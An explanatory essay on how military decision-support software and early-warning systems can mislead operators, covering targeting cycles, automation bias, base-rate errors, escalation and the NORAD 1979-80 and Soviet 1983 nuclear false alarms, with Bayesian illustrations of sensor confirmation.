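# How military AI can mislead its operators and speed up crises: false warnings, targeting software and drone swarms

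## How machines enter the decision to use force

Armed forces have used computers to help direct weapons and to tell whether they are under attack since the late 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an early American example, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which used one of the first computer networks to connect early-warning systems to the centres controlling fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles.

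Most military software of this kind is a decision-support system, which gathers and analyses information and offers a person targets, warnings or options, but does not itself use force. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by what they produce. Some describe the situation (a map of enemy positions), some predict what will happen (where a column will probably move next) and some prescribe an action (which target to hit, and with what). Older systems follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large sets of examples, and people often struggle to trace how it reached an output.

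Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person once it is activated. Diplomats have spent years arguing about such weapons and much less time on decision support. But a person who is formally in charge of every shot can still kill the wrong people if a decision-support system gives them wrong information.

### From sensor to strike

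The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and the review of its effects. Armed forces divide it up differently, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that in practice the steps overlap and loop back. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates the steps with a fictional story, told in pictures and text, about an army watching a town in a neighbouring country. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, made it with the AI Now Institute. Both organisations are critics of military AI and created the story to show how things go wrong, but they say the technology in it is already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

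The cycle starts with sensor data, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and phone locations. People can't look at all of it. By 2019 American drones in the Middle East had recorded over 4 million hours of footage, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Before automation, analysts went through such video by eye. Software now collects and links these streams. The next step is detection, in which a program picks out an object or a change. In the story, algorithms scan satellite images of the town and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

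Identification means working out what, or who, the software has found. The army in the story tracks every phone that enters the area around the community centre. One phone sends a text, and a translation program translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program has already used call records, social-media contacts and street cameras to score each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force. Christo's score is seven, which meets the threshold.

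Nomination puts the target on a list, with a priority and usually a proposed weapon. People disagree about how much of this work software can do. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American company that advertises a chatbot for choosing munitions. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) doubt that software can reliably match weapons to targets. They see more promise in using it to schedule the aircraft, the kind of problem parcel companies solve every day. They also report that American air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and that the copies at different headquarters come to differ. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another may still list it as a target. A single shared database would prevent this error.

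At the approval step, a person accepts or rejects the nomination. The analyst in the story has three minutes to review the evidence behind Christo's score, skips part of it, and confirms the nomination. Commanders approve it and send a surveillance drone. The drone's software classifies four people loading trucks as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst urges a strike before the trucks leave.

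Software also sends the order to the weapon. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known platform of this kind, target data and firing orders go automatically to artillery units once a person gives approval. Programs then help review the damage, and the results are used to compile the next target list, so an error the review misses can carry over into the next round.

Targeting software can save a lot of labour and time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that in 2022 a team of 20 at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They think software could also greatly shorten the 72-hour cycle on which planned American air strikes still run.

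### From satellite to president

Missile-warning software reports that somebody else is attacking, and a leader decides whether to respond. American nuclear forces work under what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, and must never go off by accident or without that order. A false alarm (a warning of an attack or threat that does not exist) endangers the "never" part of the requirement, and a miss (a real attack that raises no warning) endangers the "always" part.

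*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) details the procedure for missile warning in a declassified American instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. Detection picks out a launch against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination establishes whether the missile threatens anything the United States wants to protect. Notification sends the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust the balance between catching every launch and avoiding false reports, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

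The balance between fast warnings and false ones depends on the mission. Regional commanders facing short-range missiles want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on the United States, the standard is "unambiguous" warning. The main safeguard is a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of source, usually infrared satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile before the United States retaliates. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China is developing its own early-warning and counterstrike posture, with similar exposure to false signals.

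As a smaller safeguard, the 2011 instruction requires operators in the regional system to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one, which weakens the check when a mistaken report would be most dangerous.

Time is very short. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, laid out the minutes after a Russian launch in a 2019 timeline, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*:

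| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to warning teams |
| 4 | The teams must state their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If it is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
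| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order; the Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On this schedule the president hears the options before radar has confirmed an attack, and then has about seven minutes to decide. The time is short because an attack could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. In Blair's timeline, submarines start firing at minute 35 or later, after the first explosions. A Carter administration critique, released by the National Security Archive (2019), granted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but objected that policy should not require it.

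### Grades of human control

The grades of human control are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. With a decision-support system, a nominated target stays on the list until somebody acts. With a supervised weapon, the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. Specialists call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, people set the types of target, the area and the duration beforehand, and nobody can stop an individual attack.

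Blanchard and Bruun count a supervised weapon as autonomous too, since it can work without the operator's input. A weapon does not need AI to be called autonomous, and some classifications include landmines. The same weapon can also operate at different grades. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the operator fires and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages the target by itself. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate so that one person can direct the group instead of each drone. It could operate at any of these grades.

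In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Cooper said AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but human approval shows only that somebody with authority said yes, not whether that person could have noticed a mistake. To notice one, the approver needs some information that did not come from the same software and enough time to compare the two, and Christo's analyst has neither.

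The approver also enters late in the process. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, and they worry that decision-makers will become "rubber stamps". Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its operators passively accept whatever it recommends.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, but adds that human intervention is sometimes the greater danger. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft better. American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, accordingly calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The launch example applies only partly to targeting,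 because catapult launches are much alike and engineers can test the computer against thousands of them. Each decision about whether a man is a fighter involves new circumstances, and the army may never learn whether it was right.

### Ways of being wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong output. For example, a program labels an irrigation pipe as a rocket launcher, and an officer approves the strike despite having clear video of the field. An error of omission is failing to act or check because the system raised no alert. For example, a radar operator sees an odd trace from a cruise missile but ignores it because no alarm has sounded.

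People can also trust a machine too little. In what is called algorithm aversion, they reject its advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Suppose a program has been right about mined roads 95 times in 100, and a convoy commander's own guesses have been right 70 times in 100. The program marks a road as mined, but the commander remembers one of its five failures and drives on. Experiments have found both too much trust and too little, so telling operators to be more sceptical will not always help.

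False alarms and misses are machine errors. A border sensor gives a false alarm if it registers a herd of cattle as an infantry patrol, and a miss if it fails to detect a real patrol crossing in fog. Making the sensor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms.

When a program searches for something rare, its false alarms can outnumber its correct finds even if the program is good. In a town of 10,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, a program that flags 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 90 fighters and 495 civilians. About 85 percent of the people on its list would be civilians. An officer told that the program is "95 percent accurate" would probably not guess this. Confidence scores do not reliably expose the errors, because image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn.

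### Escalation

Errors matter more when the other side can hit back. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government makes a conflict more violent on purpose, for example by bombing a capital to force a surrender. In inadvertent escalation, a government's actions make the conflict more violent by affecting the other side in ways it did not intend. A state might jam a radar to protect its bombers, unaware that its enemy relies on the same radar for nuclear warning. Accidental escalation follows from an act that no one in authority intended, such as a missile crew hitting a neutral ship.

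An attack ordered on a false warning does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Leaders intend to strike, but only because they believe something untrue. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022) treats such an attack as unintentional, listing a Russian attack based on erroneous intelligence among its scenarios for an unintended war with the West.

CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, notes that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason not to be alarmed by every collision or stray missile, but it is less reassuring about false information, because a leader who believes a false warning can authorise a war.

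Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. It weakens when a state has missiles that it must fire quickly or lose, or when a state doubts that a warning would arrive in time.

### Two routes to harm

Software can contribute to a wrongful attack in two ways while a person remains formally in charge. It can supply false information that people believe and reasonably act on. It can also leave people too little time to discover errors, even if it is usually right, either by speeding up decisions or by multiplying them until nobody can examine each one.

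Whether AI leaves less time for deliberation is partly a choice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that staff could use the hours they save to review plans more carefully, but they also expect commanders to face pressure to cut both time and staff.

When something goes wrong, each route calls for different evidence. Investigators need to establish whether anyone had, or could have had, a contrary report from an independent source if the cause was false information, and whether waiting would have revealed the error if the cause was lost time. The remedies can conflict, because a second sensor takes minutes to check. Extra time is also of little use without something to check against. With three hours instead of three minutes but no translator, Christo's analyst would still be reading the same machine translation.

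## The false missile warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. NORAD is an American-Canadian command, and its operations centre was then inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

Four command posts shared the work of judging warnings. NORAD analysed data from all the sensors and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and to an alternate centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that the other three posts also received data directly from the infrared satellites and from the newer coastal radars that watched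 for submarine-launched missiles. Data from the northern radars, which would track land-based missiles, reached them only through NORAD.

### How often the alarm went up

Officers handled a suspicious signal in up to three steps. First, the duty officers at the four posts compared their data in a missile display conference. Next, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started measures to help forces survive an attack. The last step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

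The first step was a display conference, which was usually routine. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers held another 78 and 69 in those periods to evaluate something that might threaten North America, or about two a week. Only four signals in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference.

Two of the four false warnings began with a real object. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. William Odom, a White House military aide, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two warnings, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began inside the warning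 network. NORAD had kept no records of such internal faults, and its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

### 9 November 1979

In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. NORAD was using the simulation software to test its computers, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, had wrongly reported that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one.

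The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and the same picture went automatically to the other posts. Ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post, a converted airliner for running a nuclear war, also took off, without the president on board.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how officers checked the November 9, 1979 warning in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom prepared for delivery (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The satellites and radars were working normally, and neither had detected anything. The threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. According to an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight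 minutes to declare that no attack was under way, and the test data was live for three of them.

Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went to a higher state of readiness. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, and *National Security Policy*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a complaint about the memo by David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser: "It is not possible to figure out what happened." Still, Brown is probably right on this point, because his denial is specific and dates from the same month, while Wright also repeats the story of the training tape.

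NORAD then banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Even so, test data passed as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The first time, a radar computer matched a simulated target to a real one. The second time, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. A general was watching both tests, and staff recognised the errors at once.

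### 28 May to 6 June 1980

The fault in June was simpler and came from a 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in the device that assembled these messages, began to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending, so its officers saw no missiles on their screens while SAC's screens showed hundreds.

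Brown set out the displays for Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and NORAD's own chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, fills some of the gaps:

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | None | 9,000, briefly | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; later 2,020 | 200, then 220, twelve minutes or more after SAC's first | None | None |
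| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

Nobody took alert measures on 28 May. Pavel Podvig (2023) reconstructed the events of 3 June minute by minute from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. At 2:25 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller sounded the alarm that sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC did this even when it knew the data were doubtful, because an attack could destroy any bomber still on the ground.

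NORAD gave an all-clear at 2:28. SAC's display emptied, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. At 2:31 the display filled again, this time showing 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the false numbers reached the Pentagon, whose duty officer called a display conference two minutes later. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40.

At 2:49 the duty officer nevertheless raised the meeting to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say the purpose was to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the higher conference set off its own protective measures, and at 2:51 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated as national security adviser, the president's aircraft had taxied into position earlier and held there. NORAD gave its formal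 "no" at 2:54, the conference ended at 2:57, and SAC stood down at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false number.

NORAD then installed a software trap to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the trap failed to stop it. SAC sounded the alarm again. NORAD rejected the data within about four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

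Engineers at Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was the cause. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Podvig points out that stray twos do not quite explain a display of 6 missiles or 9,000.

### A coherent picture and an incoherent one

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why every post concluded within minutes that the June data was wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving significantly different data. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed, but officers there could tell without instruments that the building was still standing.

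In November only the first of these reasons was available. Engineers had written the simulation to resemble a Soviet attack, so the missiles appeared in a plausible order, and all the posts saw the same picture. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise this picture as false. NORAD's own screens showed it too, so an officer at SAC who phoned NORAD in the first minute would have heard about the same missiles. Only the direct feeds from the satellites and radars could expose the error.

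The November warning was more believable than the June one but ended much sooner, when the data vanished after three minutes. In June the false numbers kept returning, nobody knew where they came from, and the procedures included no quick way to disregard a faulty line. Hart and Goldwater worried about the "air of confusion" that followed, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown told Carter of a related fear, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

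### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later ran the CIA. In Gates's account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

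In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019) instead dates it to 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, an essay updated in March 2020 after the Archive had published more documents. The essay still gives the test software as the cause of the false warning, although that was the cause in November 1979.

The hour in Gates's account fits June, when the threat assessment conference began at 2:49 a.m. His numbers, 250 and 2,200, are also much closer to June's 220 and 2,020 than to November's 1,400. Odom was certainly listening in June, and wrote afterwards, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The main evidence for November is Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Carter wrote on Brown's November memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", but this does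 little to settle the date, because Brzezinski never reached the president in Gates's account either.

June is also a difficult fit, because NORAD had already judged the data false by 2:49, and it is hard to see who would then have confirmed 2,200 missiles to Odom. Odom's remark also reads as if he were telling someone who had slept through the night. A third alarm may have got mixed into the story. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski about a 4 a.m. conference call on 3 October 1979 over the supposed missile off Oregon, and noted that the Pentagon should technically have included Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

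June 1980 is the more likely date. The story is second-hand, was written down many years later, and includes at least one detail from a different alarm, so it is weak evidence of how close anyone came to advising a nuclear strike.

### Did the safeguards work?

Brown called the November alarm "a freak incident" and was considerably reassured that people had overridden the computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of what happened in June. They concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people had correctly judged the false information from the electronics. They thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent, because senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack.

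In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems whose parts interact in ways no designer foresaw and which are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack for anyone to intervene. He argued that small faults in such systems will sometimes combine into large accidents, however careful the staff. Adding safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and treated the NORAD alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

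The details give Perrow and Sagan a good deal of support. The false attack in November 1979 came from a test of the warning computers. In June 1980, the false missiles appeared in a message meant to check that the lines worked. On 3 June, a conference meant to end the alarm led to an aircraft taking off, and on 6 June, the search for the fault caused it to recur.

However, the most important safeguard was also an addition to the system. Separate feeds from the sensors to several posts made the network more complicated, but without them nobody could have rejected the false warning of November 1979 in six minutes. An added safeguard seems to help when it brings in independent information rather than just passing the same data through another device.

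Sagan's stronger point is that the checks depended on luck. They worked because the sensors showed no missiles and relations with Moscow were not at their worst. If the chip had failed during the Soviet launches of March 1980, officers checking the sensors would have seen real missiles. They might still have recognized the warning as false, but more slowly and with less confidence. Sagan also argues that officials learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the design of the command system.

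Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. But when reporters asked in June whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Starting engines, which SAC considered harmless, could therefore contribute to inadvertent escalation.

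The repairs dealt with the specific weaknesses. NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending out. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the crews. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted to go further and make American forces able to survive an attack, so that a president could respond at a time of the country's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

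### What Podvig draws from June 1980

Podvig wrote the reconstruction with AI in mind, as a comment on pledges to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Podvig argues that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because computers already process the information those humans use. In June the operators had satellite and radar data showing no attack but still gave weight to a display of random numbers. If the display had been an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system produced it.

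The claim about operators' trust is open to question, because SAC's rules called for starting engines even on doubtful data, so the first alarm does not show that anyone believed the numbers. The alarm fits better with another of Podvig's points, that the assumptions behind a procedure matter more than the technology. Officers who expect a surprise attack at any minute will write checklists for one and interpret odd signals as signs of one. The checklists had no procedure for a warning system that nobody trusted. On 6 June SAC sounded the alarm although everyone knew that the system was producing false messages, and then kept crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

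Podvig concludes that the design of the network matters more than whether it contains AI. But the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 suggest one way AI could make a difference. Officers caught the June error partly because the raw numbers were absurd. Software that merges many inputs into one plausible assessment could hide such numbers. Its operators would then depend on sensors whose data does not pass through it, as officers did in November.

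## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellite system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The error began in the sensor system itself, so the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had little else to check the warning against. During the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors had worked properly, and officers could use them to check the false displays.

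### Sunlight on clouds

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko ("eye"). Soviet radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detected the launch itself might extend this to 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. But Oko was unreliable. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, counted 13 satellites launched between 1972 and 1979, of which only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosive charges that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way.

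Each satellite used an infrared telescope to look for the hot exhaust of a rocket. Sunlight reflected from clouds and snow is also bright in infrared, so a warning satellite has to distinguish it from exhaust. American satellites looked down at the whole face of the Earth and filtered out most of the reflections with onboard processing. Oko's designers instead chose long, elliptical orbits that carried the satellites high over northern Europe, from which the American missile fields appeared at the edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and any reflected sunlight would have to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbs most of it.

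Cosmos 1382 was the satellite on watch on the night of the alarm. Forden and his co-authors calculated that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun just as the alarm sounded, an alignment that is possible only near an equinox. They think high clouds over Malmstrom, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, reflected sunlight straight at the satellite instead of scattering it. The satellite's viewing angle, which usually suppressed reflections, made these far brighter. As one cloud after another reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

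Forden and colleagues offer the cloud explanation as a guess, but it fits what the Soviet investigation reportedly found. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the investigators blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting. The military had accepted Oko for service only in December 1982, so this was its first autumn on full duty.

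### What Petrov knew and reported

Petrov commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that received Oko's data. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he remembered a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike".

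The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Operators who watched the satellite's pictures directly could not see any missiles, but Petrov's instructions gave priority to the computer's output. According to a Chatham House case study, Petrov also checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection that only Cosmos 1382 was in the right place to see. If the readings did match, the most likely reason is that they had passed through the same faulty software.

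Petrov disbelieved the alert partly because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had flaws. The computer confirmed a target only after it passed 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all under those conditions. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided within five minutes that the alarm was false. He later put the odds at 50-50, and felt sure only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

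Podvig thinks the computer had already passed the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. If so, Petrov's superiors already had the computer's warning when he told them he thought it was wrong. In the popular version, he kept the alarm from them. The BBC article says so too, but a few paragraphs later it says he phoned headquarters to report a malfunction. Some details of his story remain uncertain. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that he gave different versions in different interviews, for instance about whether his orders allowed him to use what the visual operators told him.

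### Did he prevent a war?

The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood above Petrov's. If the General Staff had accepted the alarm as valid, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political and military leadership, who could then have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This command connected the Soviet launch network, which in peacetime was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could have ordered a launch only after that proof, and they could still have chosen not to.

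Soviet planners could wait because they expected enough of their weapons to survive an attack. According to one document that Podvig cites, they assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Earlier errors had also spread through the command system without leading to a launch. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army withdrew it about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed it.

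Another argument is that a launch would have needed confirmation from radar. PIR Center says the main warning centre would have checked the alarm against other sensors, and names over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect distant launches. But according to Podvig's history of the warning system, these radars never played a significant part in it. The ordinary radars worked, but they would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. The lack of a radar track was therefore not evidence either way when Petrov made his call. Ten minutes later it would have been very strong evidence of a false alarm, with time left before the first warheads could arrive.

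Bruce Blair, who drew up the launch timeline described earlier, was more pessimistic. In a quotation reprinted in Paste's *Happy 35th Anniversary to the Closest the World Has Come* (2019), he said the whole Soviet system was "geared to expect an attack" and to retaliate very quickly. One weakness of Podvig's account of the procedure is that it rests largely on memoirs and interviews, since almost no documents on these incidents are available. Podvig also accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way.

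Still, Podvig's argument is stronger. Without Petrov, the alarm would have led to war only if three command centres and the country's leaders had believed in a five-missile attack and then dropped their plan to wait for explosions. Petrov stopped the error at the first check, without knowing whether the later ones would catch it.

The later barriers would have depended on frightened people. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Yuri Andropov, who had launched it and now led the country, said the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to deploy in Europe could arrive in about six minutes. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the use of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet missile units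 went on combat alert. Afterwards Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, warned that such exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. The National Security Archive (2018), which published many of the Soviet documents, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was ever imminent but concluded that the risk of war by miscalculation had grown. If Oko had raised its alarm during Able Archer, Petrov could not have relied so easily on his belief that an attack out of the blue was unlikely.

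### What an alarm is worth

Probability theory can show how much that thought matters. The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm a year, so the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 1 in 365, or about 0.27 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm means an attack is:

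(chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)

This gives 0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.00274), or about 0.4 percent. More than 99 percent of the sensor's alarms are false, for the same reason that most of the people flagged in the earlier town example were civilians.

In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day. The same alarm from the same sensor would then have about a 27 percent chance of being real, even though the sensor is no more accurate. If anything, the true probability would be lower, because crises also bring more exercises, jamming and test launches that can set off false alarms.

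The number of missiles in the alarm also matters. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would first appear as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 50, and even in the crisis the probability drops from 27 percent to below 1 percent. This calculation puts numbers on Petrov's reasoning, which would have failed him if the clouds had been more extensive. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles.

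A second sensor does not depend on this kind of luck. Suppose that on the same ordinary day, a second sensor is wrong once in 1,000 times, whether or not there is an attack. If it confirms the alarm, the odds of an attack rise 999-fold, which raises the probability from 0.4 percent to about 78 percent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to less than 1 in 250,000.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that always fools the second sensor as well, such as a simulation fed into both or the same error in their software:

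| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 0.4% | 27% |
| Both sensors, fully independent | 78% | 99.7% |
| Both, with 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 25% | 97% |
| Both, with 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 3.5% | 78% |

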